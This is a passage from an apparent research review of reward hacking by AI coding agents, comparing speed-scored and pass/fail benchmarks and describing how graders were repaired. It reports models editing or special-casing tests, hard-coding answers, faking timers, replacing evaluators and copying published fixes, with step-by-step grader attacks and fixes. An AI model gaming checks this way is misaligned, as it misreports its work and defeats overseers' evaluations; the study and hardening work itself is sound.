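In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up code that selects rows from a dataset. Consecutive rows can be copied as a block, which is about 100 times faster than collecting them one by one. To check that the rows were consecutive, the expert's patch compared every requested row number with the expected sequence, while Claude's patch checked only the first, middle and last. Given a request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, Claude's patch would wrongly return rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, which almost never reveal this error.

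A demanding speed target can rule out hacks that produce only a small real speedup. GPT-5, for example, sped up NumPy's exponential function with a table of stored answers, but the table covered only 16-bit numbers and the function's default settings, while the expert improved the function itself. GSO times each patch on varied workloads, so a trick that speeds up one of them can beat the original code and still fall far short of the expert's patch.

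The target is much less effective against hacks that skip most of the work. Claude's three-number check takes less time than the expert's full comparison, and a patch that falsified the timer could meet any target.

The low figure also partly reflects how hard GSO is, since its target rules out honest attempts as well as hacks. If a model succeeds on 10% of tasks and 2% of its attempts are hacks, a fifth of its successes are hacks. When GSO's developers adjusted the scores for detected hacks, OpenAI's o3 fell from second place to sixth.

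### Gains that disappear outside the benchmark

The highest rates on speed-scored tasks come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Three models had 100 steps to improve each program while seeing only one score. The researchers then measured the result with a second, hidden score. Instead of looking for tricks, they counted a hack if the visible score had improved but the hidden one had not.

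By this measure, 73.8% of optimizations on 43 KernelBench tasks were hacks, compared with 46.8% on 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of problems such as scheduling and packing. These averages include runs in which the models reviewed their own work for signs of hacking. In runs without such reviews, the rates were 78.5% on KernelBench and 44.1% on ALE-Bench.

| Model, without self-review | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
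|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The models rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks, although the ALE-Bench rates are uncertain because there were so few tasks.

Much of what this study counts as cheating is ordinary overfitting, which can happen without any attempt to exploit the grader. On ALE-Bench, the visible score uses some of the test cases and the hidden score uses all of them, so a program that fits the visible cases too closely counts as a hack.

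On KernelBench, the visible score is the speed of one kernel, and the hidden score is the speed of training a whole model that uses it. If an operation takes 1% of the training time and an honest kernel runs it 1.2 times as fast, training as a whole becomes less than 0.2% faster, which timing noise can easily hide. The study also counts kernels that fail in the hidden evaluation, whether because of a trick or an ordinary bug.

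Neither benchmark is pass/fail. ALE-Bench gives higher scores to better solutions rather than faster ones. The gap between 73.8% and 46.8% is therefore weak evidence about how speed rewards compare with pass/fail rewards.

In the study, longer searches on KernelBench more often found improvements that existed only in the visible score. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

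*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured hacking on kernel tasks in a similar way across a series of agents. An automated process produced the series by repeatedly rewriting the software around a model and keeping versions that scored well on other tasks. The hack rate fell along the series, although the process never selected for honesty. So more optimization doesn't always lead to more hacking, at least when the score used for selection is separate from the one the agent can exploit.

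### Programs that pass only the visible tests

Zhao and colleagues later built SpecBench to make a similar comparison with tests instead of speed. Its 30 tasks require writing large programs, from a simple data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might check sorting and another grouping, while a hidden test would use both in one query.

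Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. The 90th-percentile gap also grew with program size, rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution.

One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognized the test programs and looked up the answers in a table. This large-scale special-casing would earn the full reward under a pass/fail scheme based on the visible tests.

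But some of SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden test scores comes from unfinished work. A C compiler that an AI agent wrote with human guidance passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as ones that call a function with too many arguments. The compiler worked well on valid programs, and nobody had tested it on invalid ones.

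### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), the benchmark that Khursheed and colleagues used, avoids this ambiguity because only a hack can pass its tests. Its designers used a model to alter the tests for problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

In the one-off version, a single test has the wrong expected answer. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different answer for the same input. The model's instructions are to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that is wrong. A model that passes has almost certainly broken these instructions.

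On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, five leading models cheated between 39% and 76% of the time. GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 76%. It also cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, but on just 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The SWE-bench tasks involve many files and gave the model more tools, so the problems themselves may not explain the whole difference.

*ImpossibleBench* found that models edited tests, wrote special cases for them, and returned objects that compare as equal to anything. Models also wrote functions that count their own calls. If one test expects 4 and the next expects 5 for the same input, such a function can return 4 the first time and 5 the second. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

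The wording of the prompt affected GPT-5's cheating rate more on contest problems than on SWE-bench. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems with a looser prompt, but on only 1% with a strict prompt that told it to stop if it found a flawed test. On SWE-bench, loosening the prompt raised its cheating rate from 54% to 66%.

These rates are for tasks where every honest attempt fails, which is when a pass/fail reward most strongly favors hacks. They don't measure how often the same models would cheat on tasks they can solve.

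### Tests that honest solutions can pass

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) studied mostly solvable problems. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and gave each agent a folder containing the tests and their expected answers, which it could read and edit. They also kept some tests hidden, used language models to review the code, and checked suspicious cases by hand.

The tests for nine problems were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers. The table separates these problems from the 145 clear ones.

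| Behavior | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers or altered tests, clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution, clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The agents rarely cheated on clear problems, even when they could see the answers. They cheated much more often when the tests rejected some correct programs. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference fits the results of *ImpossibleBench*. Gabor and colleagues add that some of the cheating on impossible tasks is correcting a wrong test. This breaks the instructions, but a user might want it.

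Claude Sonnet 4's cheating rate depends heavily on whether heuristic solutions count as cheating. These solutions work for some inputs and guess for the rest. One kind solves small cases by brute force and returns 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions misaligned but not reward hacks, since they may be a model's best effort at a problem it can't solve. Most failed the visible tests and so would have received no pass/fail reward, but three passed even the hidden tests.

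### Shortcuts on longer tasks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Kunvar Thaman tested how often 13 models take shortcuts when an honest solution exists but requires several steps. The tasks fell into four families: processing data, searching logs, reconstructing files and optimizing performance.

In one task, a model had to search a large log file for certain entries, which took an honest agent about eight tool calls. o3 listed the folder's contents, found a file where the grader stored the answers, and copied them in two calls. The benchmark counts this as an exploit even though the final answer is correct.

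Each task also has a harder version with the same available shortcuts but more data, tighter time and memory limits, and extra checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. The table shows exploit rates for five of the models.

| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
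| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions. The increases for the two Claude models are not statistically significant on their own, but the pattern across all 13 models is. This pattern would also be expected if models turn to shortcuts when honest work gets harder.

Cheating rates also rose when Thaman joined tasks into chains, most sharply at the fifth step, which is the first that the grader checks against information the model can't see. A model can test its own work in the earlier steps, but from the fifth step on it has to submit a result without knowing whether it is good enough.

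Exploit rates were highest on the performance tasks, but the difference between task families was small. Averaged over the 13 models, the rate was 5.4% on performance tasks and 5.1% on log searches, where speed isn't rewarded. It was 4.0% on file reconstruction and 3.1% on data processing. In one attempt at a performance task, a model reasoned that changing the number of timed repetitions would raise its reported speedup without making the code much faster.

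Differences between models were much larger. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but V3 then learned mainly by imitation and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's overall exploit rate was 0.6%, and R1-Zero's was 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. The comparison also can't show which kind of reward was responsible.

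### Finding the published fix

Hack rates can be much higher than these when models look up an existing fix. In June 2026, Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. A second model read records of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks and judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

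Most of the retrieved fixes came from the web. In 57% of all attempts, the model found the accepted change or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost exactly. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history for the later version containing the fix.

Jain then removed the history and blocked most internet access, which reduced the model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of its earlier successes used a retrieved fix, the model had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks. Since its score fell by only 14 points, it could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

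This resembles the experiment with the overwritable test function, where the trained model also hacked problems it could solve. Difficulty may make a model more likely to take a shortcut, but a model that has learned to cheat can also cheat on easy tasks.

Gui tested what models do when there is no fix to look up. The study used 20 tasks from Linux and two other large open-source projects, with the network blocked and all later history removed. Eight recent models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, tried each task three times. Since none could look up the answer, the results count attempts to cheat, not successful hacks.

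Nearly all the models searched for the fix, and at least one did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. They usually began by working on the task itself and looked for later versions only after getting stuck. Some examined the project's raw storage for deleted changes or searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code. Gui's rules are fairly strict, because listing a system's installed source code can count as an attempt even though it can also be ordinary work.

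In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed and tried to download it. It checked whether the connection had failed, searched the project's history, and then worked out a fix on its own. In training, rewarding that fix would also reinforce the failed search.

Gui attributes these searches to earlier training on tasks that leaked their answers. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it is plausible because the Qwen Team saw the same behavior develop during training.

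Gui also ran Claude Opus 4.8, the model in Cursor's audit, and found almost none of this behavior except a search of installed packages for a task about a build problem, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but this is hard to accept as a general claim given Jain's 63%. Jain's agents could use the web and edit code, while Gui's could only read files and propose a plan. Apparently, a model that hardly looks for existing fixes in one setup can still retrieve most of its fixes in another.

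A model that retrieved a published fix would earn either kind of reward. On an optimization task based on a real project, a copy of the expert's patch would pass the tests and match the expert's speedup, so it would meet even GSO's 95% requirement.

### Whether newer models cheat more

Cursor's results suggest that cheating is increasing, at least among Claude models. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, removing the history and restricting internet access lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7 by 4.3 and Opus 4.8 by 9.1, all at maximum effort. The drop did not grow between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (3.8 points) and GPT-5.5 (3.4 points).

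Other studies have found different results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. Gabor and colleagues extended their tests to models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no significant overall trend, although Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less over time. In SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

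These results may conflict partly because the studies measure different things. SpecBench's gap includes features that a model failed to build properly, and better models make fewer such mistakes. Cursor's audit measures how well a model can find a published answer, which more capable models do better.

*CheatBench* (2026) measures separately whether a model finds a shortcut and whether it then uses it. The tasks contain planted clues that lead to an answer the model isn't supposed to use. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of these clues than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and used a smaller share of the ones they found. This comparison covers tasks such as creative writing and protein design, not coding. If coding is similar, hack rates measured on models from 2025 may be too low for current ones, whether the task rewards speed or only passing tests.

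## Comparisons within one study or domain

The hack rates reported so far come from studies that differ in their models, tasks and definitions of a hack. Comparing tasks within one study, or models within one domain, removes some of these differences.

### One model on two benchmarks

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted how often an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked two sets of tasks. HCAST contains software tasks, many of them with a pass/fail score. RE-Bench contains research engineering tasks, some of which ask for faster code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports hacks in 0.7% of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or roughly 30% of runs.

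On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. In a small replication, o3 had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, and it hacked in all 10 runs. The grader accepts any model close enough to a reference model, so the script can copy the reference model and skip the training. A pass/fail grader would accept the copy too, but the original script already passes, so on this task the motive to hack clearly came from the speed score.

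METR suggests three other possible causes for the gap between the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files.

METR also looked for hacks differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it read the runs with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found hacks. Reading every run turned up many more, because many attempts at hacking had failed. METR couldn't use unusually high scores to find hacks on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1, so it asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to flag suspicious runs and checked those by hand.

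Detection alone probably doesn't explain the gap in hack rates between RE-Bench and HCAST. METR used both a monitoring model and a search for high scores on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Together they found five hacks, of which the monitor caught four and the search caught three. For HCAST to have the same true hack rate as RE-Bench, the monitor would have had to miss about 98% of the hacks on HCAST.

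Some hacks on RE-Bench had nothing to do with speed. On a task about programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success. On a kernel task, it searched the running grader for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the synchronization that the timer relied on. Returning the grader's answer would also have earned a pass/fail reward, and only disabling the synchronization was specific to speed.

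METR's definition of a hack also affects the count. METR counted attempts to read contest answers that didn't exist, but left out a task that forbids most PyTorch operations because it couldn't tell whether models were cheating or had forgotten the rule.

The wording of the prompt can also matter. In the replication, warning o3 that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced hacking from 10 of 10 runs to 3 of 10. METR had found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

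### Habits from earlier training

METR treats these hacks as evidence of what o3 learned in training, so some of its cheating on speed tasks could come from pass/fail training.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides some evidence that this can happen. It tested four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first with further training, which included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, some of them automatically checked math and coding problems. The second model exploited flawed tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

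The increase was largest on coding tasks, where the exploit rate roughly quadrupled on average, compared with a 43% rise on other tasks. Two of the three coding tasks used contest problems with one wrong test, and none of the three scored speed. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them.

One of the pairs is Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. Baronio and colleagues began their speed-rewarded training with QwQ-32B, so any hacking by their model could partly come from earlier training that did not reward speed. The same is possible in any speed-rewarded run that starts from a reasoning model.

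### Kernel models trained for correctness

Comparing kernel-writing models with each other avoids the difference in subject between HCAST and RE-Bench. *AutoTriton* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a useful case because its reward ignored speed. Its 8-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 if its code passed the tests and contained the marker that declares a Triton kernel, and 0 otherwise.

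They also trained a version without the marker rule. The table shows how many outputs lacked the marker on KernelBench's 100 Level 1 tasks and on 166 tasks from another benchmark, TritonBench-T.

| Model | KernelBench Level 1 | TritonBench-T |
|---|---|---|
| Before any kernel training | 10 | 66 |
| After imitating examples | 4 | 4 |
| After pass/fail training without the marker rule | 25 | 18 |
| After pass/fail training with the marker rule | 6 | 5 |

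Without the rule, pass/fail training raised the number of Level 1 outputs with no kernel from 4 to 25. Some of these outputs may have failed the tests, so the number of successful hacks may be lower than 25. But the increase shows that a model can learn to avoid writing kernels when it isn't rewarded for speed.

The marker rule stopped most of this, but a model could satisfy it by writing a kernel and never calling it. Most outputs did so when Li and colleagues skipped the imitation stage. They suggest that a speed reward might help, presumably because a program that leaves the work to PyTorch gains little speed. This would not work until the model could write kernels faster than PyTorch's. Before then, a copy of the PyTorch program can earn a higher reward than a genuine kernel, as the rewards in Baronio and colleagues' runs showed.

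Liu and colleagues measured a Level 1 hack rate of about 10% for AutoTriton, which was trained for correctness, and 1.7% for their own speed-rewarded model. AutoTriton's rate was about six times as high.

The comparison is unfair to AutoTriton, however. Liu and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it ran no new kernel, and their grader had rejected such programs throughout their own model's training, while AutoTriton's grader only searched for the marker. A model trained against a particular check should do well on it later, whether it now hacks less or has switched to hacks that the check misses.

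Woo and colleagues tested AutoTriton too, along with several other models. The next table shows the share of single attempts at Level 1 tasks that their stricter check rejected because the code wasn't a genuine kernel.

| Model | Most recent kernel training | Not a genuine kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 30% |
| KernelLLM | imitation | 68% |
| AutoTriton | pass/fail reward | 35% |
| Woo and colleagues' first version | imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 25% |
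| The same version | speed reward | 12% |
| Woo and colleagues' second version | imitation of GPT-OSS 120B | 57% |
| The same version | speed reward | 31% |

These figures include code that would have failed the tests anyway, so they aren't quite hack rates. KernelLLM has the highest figure even though it learned only by imitation, so a model can produce fake kernels without any reward encouraging them. Speed-rewarded training roughly halved the figure in both of Woo and colleagues' versions. However, their grader gave zero reward to code that wasn't a genuine kernel, and the improvement may come from that rule.

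Woo and colleagues used their own method to train Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, the model AutoTriton also started from. The original model wrote at least one genuine kernel in ten attempts on 49% of Level 2 tasks. AutoTriton did so on 11%, and Woo and colleagues' version on 86%. The two trained models differed in their training examples and graders as well as their rewards.

The examples could matter a lot. Some of AutoTriton's examples came from PyTorch's compiler, and Woo and colleagues show a program from a public set of compiler-generated kernels that leaves a convolution to the library. A model that imitates such programs may learn to leave the hard step to the library before it receives any reward.

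### AutoTriton and CUDA-L1

The gap between AutoTriton's 10% and the 32.8% of programs in which *CUDA-L1* found its timer trick doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding speed, because almost everything else differs between the two studies too.

| | AutoTriton | CUDA-L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | pass/fail | speedup |
| Starting model | Seed-Coder, 8 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters |
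| Kernel language | Triton | CUDA |
| Training tasks | 6,302 collected or generated tasks | KernelBench itself |
| Programs examined | the released model's Level 1 outputs | 250 programs from early speed-rewarded training |
| Hack counted | running no new kernel | hiding work from the timer |
| Protection during training | a search for the kernel marker | none against this trick |

The 10% and 32.8% figures count entirely different hacks. Hiding work from a timer would not have raised AutoTriton's reward, and Liu and colleagues' 10% doesn't include that trick. The 32.8% leaves out programs that relied on the library. *CUDA-L1* counts a program as successful if it runs and gives the right answers, so a copy of the reference program would qualify.

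*CUDA-L1* also trained its model with a pass/fail stage before training it further with a speed reward. In the pass/fail stage, the model wrote programs, the grader discarded those that failed, and the model trained on the rest. This is equivalent to a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without subtracting the average reward.

*CUDA-L1* reports no hacks from the pass/fail stage, but this doesn't show that there were none. The paper doesn't describe looking for hacks at that stage, and it wouldn't have counted a copied reference as one. A correct program that happened to use a second stream would have passed and stayed in the training data, though it would have had no advantage over other correct programs.

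The training method also changed between the stages. In the pass/fail stage, failed programs had no effect on the model. In the speed-rewarded stage, training discouraged below-average programs, and the prompt contained earlier programs with their scores. Even a careful count of hacks in both stages could not have separated the effect of the reward from the effects of these changes.

### One model, both rewards

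To test this directly, researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same correctness check, reward only some of the copies for speed, and count the hacks in each group. Two studies come close to this design.

Woo and colleagues compared the six mixtures of correctness and speed described earlier, and all six trained models scored 100% for genuine kernels. But the starting model had also scored 100%, because a task counted if any of ten attempts was genuine. On single attempts, 75% of the starting model's kernels were genuine, which left room for change in both directions, but they don't report that figure for the trained models.

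*RLPF* compares rewards on ordinary programs as well as kernels. It trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages and tested it on 306 others. One version received a pass/fail reward, and another received a reward based only on running time. A third received a combined reward that also gave a little credit to programs that failed at a late stage. All three had the same training data, random seed and grader.

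| Reward | Correct | Correct and faster than the baseline | Correct and at least as fast as the expert's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Pass/fail | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.7% |
| Combined | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% |

*RLPF* reports no hack rates for these versions. It tested them with the grader used to train them, so a hack that worked in training would count as a correct program in this table, and perhaps as a fast one.

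The results suggest that neither speed-rewarded version found a timer trick that worked on every task. If one had, nearly all of its correct programs should have matched the expert's speed, but only 47% did in each version, compared with 50% for the original model and 33% for the pass/fail version. This doesn't rule out tricks that worked on only a few tasks, or wrong programs that passed because the tests checked too little.

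*CUDA Agent* also compares two rewards, but both are based on speed. One uses the raw speedup and the other uses a few fixed scores. The model trained on raw speedups was correct about as often but produced slower kernels.

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model with each reward, pass/fail and speed, on the same tasks and with the same grader, and then counted hacks per attempt. Studies that vary the reward don't report such counts, and the controlled experiments that count hacks vary something else, such as whether the model can overwrite its test function or whether the grader checks for a kernel marker.

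### The rates side by side

The table below collects the main hack rates from this and earlier sections. The fifth column shows what the counted hacks had to get past to earn a reward or a good score.

| Model or study | Reward or score | Hack rate | How hacks were found | Protection | Measured during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CUDA-L1* | speed | 32.8% of 250 programs | count of one timer trick | none | yes |
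| Liu and colleagues, 14B model | speed | about 20% of Level 2 outputs, falling to 3% | record of kernels that ran | grader rejected the hacks | yes |
| SOL-ExecBench agents | speed | 14.5% of submissions | automatic checks and a model | checks rejected the hacks | no |
| GSO models | speed target | 30% of attempts | repeated verdicts by GPT-5 | tests and the speed target | no |
| AutoTriton | pass/fail | about 10% of Level 1 outputs | record of kernels that ran | search for a marker | no, afterwards |
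| Qwen3 4B, overwritable test function | pass/fail | about 79% of answers | the real tests | none | no, afterwards |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, number game | pass/fail | about 96% of attempts | exact check of the arithmetic | none | at the end |
| o3 on HCAST | often pass/fail | 0.7% of runs | a model, then people | varied by task | no |
| o3 on RE-Bench | mixed, including speed | about 30% of runs | high scores, then people | varied by task | no |

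Averaging these figures can support opposite conclusions, depending on which rows are included. If we leave out RE-Bench, because its scores are mixed, and use Liu and colleagues' final 3%, the speed rows average 20% and the pass/fail rows average 46%. Pass/fail rewards then look more than twice as easy to cheat. But two of the pass/fail rows come from experiments that deliberately left the tests open to tampering. Without those two, the pass/fail average falls to about 5%, and speed rewards look four times as easy to cheat.

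A figure like 32.8% could also come from a much lower rate per attempt. KernelBench has 250 tasks, so *CUDA-L1* probably examined one program per task, and it may have chosen the fastest. If 5% of a model's attempts use a timer trick that always produces the fastest program, and someone keeps the fastest of eight attempts at each task, the trick will appear in about 34% of the programs kept. This is because the chance that none of the eight attempts uses it is 0.95⁸, or 66%.

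AutoTriton's 10% could instead understate hacking, since it is a share of all outputs, including those that failed. For training, the share among passing programs matters more, because only those earn a reward. Li and colleagues report that 36% of AutoTriton's single attempts at Level 1 tasks passed. If hacks made up 10% of attempts and all of them passed, they would account for about 28% of the passing programs. That is close to *CUDA-L1*'s figure, although the calculation combines measurements from two groups that tested the model differently.

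The table leaves out the shares of hackable tasks from the audits, which count tasks instead of attempts.

A reported rate can depend as much on the detector as on the denominator. For the same released AutoTriton model, Liu and colleagues found hacks in about 10% of Level 1 outputs, while Woo and colleagues' check rejected 35% of single attempts. The reward can't explain this difference, which is larger than the gap between AutoTriton's 10% and *CUDA-L1*'s 32.8%.

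## What happened when graders were repaired

A grader that models often cheat may still be useful if engineers can fix it quickly. Ease of repair is therefore a separate kind of robustness, which hack rates don't measure. A good repair stops hacks without rejecting legitimate solutions, and it is more useful if it works for many tasks.

### Fixing the timer

*CUDA-L1* repaired the flaw that let 82 programs hide work in a second stream. Before placing its end marker, the grader now makes the main stream wait for every other stream the code has created, so the recorded time includes the hidden work. One change covers all 250 KernelBench tasks because they use the same timer, but the grader must first find every stream.

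Another repair catches code that returns an unfinished result, such as an object that delays its computation until something reads it. The grader checks that the output is PyTorch's standard array type, is on the right device, and has memory allocated to it.

The project also reduced ordinary timing errors. The grader runs the reference and the generated program in random order because whichever runs second tends to benefit from a warmed-up GPU. It divides the measurements into seven groups, averages each group, and uses the median of the seven averages, so one bad group has little effect. It then rounds the speedup toward 1, so 1.118 becomes 1.11. Rechecking large speedups on a second GPU removes some of the remaining errors.

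The SOL-ExecBench grader that Lin and colleagues built also copies the inputs to new memory addresses before each timed run, so a program can't use an old address to look up a stored answer. It checks the memory addresses of the timing functions before and after the code runs to detect whether the code has replaced them. To stop programs from hiding work, it bans extra streams and counts the running threads.

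### The shortest possible running time

Lin and colleagues also calculate how fast each task could run on a given GPU. The GPU has to do the arithmetic and move the data, and it can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

One of the tasks multiplies two matrices and adds a third. Moving the data, about 126 megabytes, takes at least 0.016 milliseconds on a GPU that moves 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, at least 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the lower bound on the task's runtime.

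Suppose the reported time for a kernel on this task is 0.02 milliseconds. The GPU could have moved the data in that time but couldn't have done the arithmetic. Lin and colleagues treat such a result as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculated bound.

This test can expose a trick that nobody has seen before, but only if the trick produces an impossibly short time. If the baseline takes 0.2 milliseconds, a kernel that fakes a time of 0.1 milliseconds appears twice as fast as the baseline but stays above the bound, so the test misses it.

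The bound can also be wrong, because the tool that calculates it uses the inputs' sizes but not their values. A legitimate program can run faster than the bound by skipping unnecessary arithmetic. For example, the *CUDA-L1* program that ran 64 times as fast by skipping multiplications by zero might trigger an inspection.

### What timer repairs cost

Banning extra streams also blocks legitimate programs that use them to run several tasks at once. Lin and colleagues accept this because the large kernels used in language models usually gain little from multiple streams.

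The automatic checks still miss some hacks, so a language model reads every submission before it runs, looking for disguised ways of creating streams or storing results. Some submissions contained compiled machine code written as text, which a reader of the source code can't easily inspect. People also review every kernel that might become a new baseline.

Zhong and colleagues found that automated repairs can make a grader reject legitimate solutions. In their method, one model attacks the grader, another patches it, and a check confirms that an honest solution still passes. For KernelBench, they ran this check only on the reference solution. The patches blocked a standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code, which the task instructions recommend but the reference solution doesn't use.

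The final grader stopped every attack in the researchers' test, but it also rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. After the researchers relaxed two of the defenses, the grader still stopped the attacks and accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's, about as many as the original grader had accepted.

### Sharing repairs between kernel tasks

The repairs cut the success rate of attacks on KernelBench's matrix multiplication task to zero, from 76% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. The repair process covered KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks and allowed a patch from one task to be used in another. The final grader for the matrix multiplication task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

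The process also revealed that a program can raise its speedup by slowing down the baseline. One program searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it do extra work before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. The attacker that found this trick could read the grader's code, and none of 49 attempts without that access found it.

One repair is often not enough, though. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, describe a kernel task that needed five. The task was to average the numbers along one dimension of a large array. The grader already ran in its own container, a closed-off software environment, and used an external timer. The attacks and repairs went as follows:

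1. The attacker replaced the stored reference answers with zeros and returned zeros. The repair stopped its files from reaching those answers.
2. It read the reference answers and returned them. The repair ran the attacker's code before the grader produced the answers.
3. It changed the reference program. The repair moved that program to a protected location.
4. It gave correct answers during the correctness check and zeros during the timed runs. The repair checked every timed output.
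5. It calculated the answer once and reused it, because every timed run had the same input. The repair supplied a new input each time.

The next three attacks failed. Only the last two hacks depended on the timed runs, and the repairs for both extended the correctness check to those runs.

Both studies counted a faked speedup as a successful attack only if the reported speedup was at least 12 times in Zhong and colleagues' study or 10 times in Zeng and colleagues'. A program that faked a twofold speedup would count as a failed attack, even though it would earn a higher speed reward. An attack rate of zero therefore doesn't show that a timer is safe for training.

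### Keeping the model away from the tests

Isolation can also protect pass/fail tests. The model works in one container, and the grader copies only the requested files into another, where the model can't change the tests or the programs that run them. Hiding the tests also prevents the model from reading the expected answers and copying them.

Thaman measured the effect of four such protections in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

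| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or markers that change with each task | 5.2% |
| Extra checks on intermediate steps | 4.4% |
| Access only to the files the task needs | 4.1% |
| Separate grader with strict output rules | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the repairs lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms. The share of tasks the models solved fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman expects further repairs to bring smaller gains as models learn to find subtler exploits.

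Zeng and colleagues tested isolation on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They told Claude Opus 5 to cheat but didn't show it the grader's code. Isolation alone cut its success rate from 69.9% to 30.1%. Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair by a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then lowered it to 12.1%. The first two rounds alone had lowered it to 18.3%. When Claude tried to solve the tasks honestly, its success rate fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%.

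Isolation worked especially well against known ways of tampering with the grader. When the researchers gave Claude eight published tricks, such as replacing the Python program that runs the tests, isolation cut Claude's success rate from 95.4% to 18.3%. Engineers can apply isolation, like the timer fix in *CUDA-L1*, without studying each task's tests.

But isolation can fail if the grader copies too much. In one task, the model had to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The grader copied the whole project folder, including tests the model had altered. The first repair copied only the file that needed fixing and supplied the grader's own tests. An attacker then used that file to replace the function the tests used to compare results. After further repairs, another attack returned made-up answers for the test cases. Isolation can't prevent this kind of attack, because the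 submitted file is supposed to produce the answers.

### Adding the missing tests

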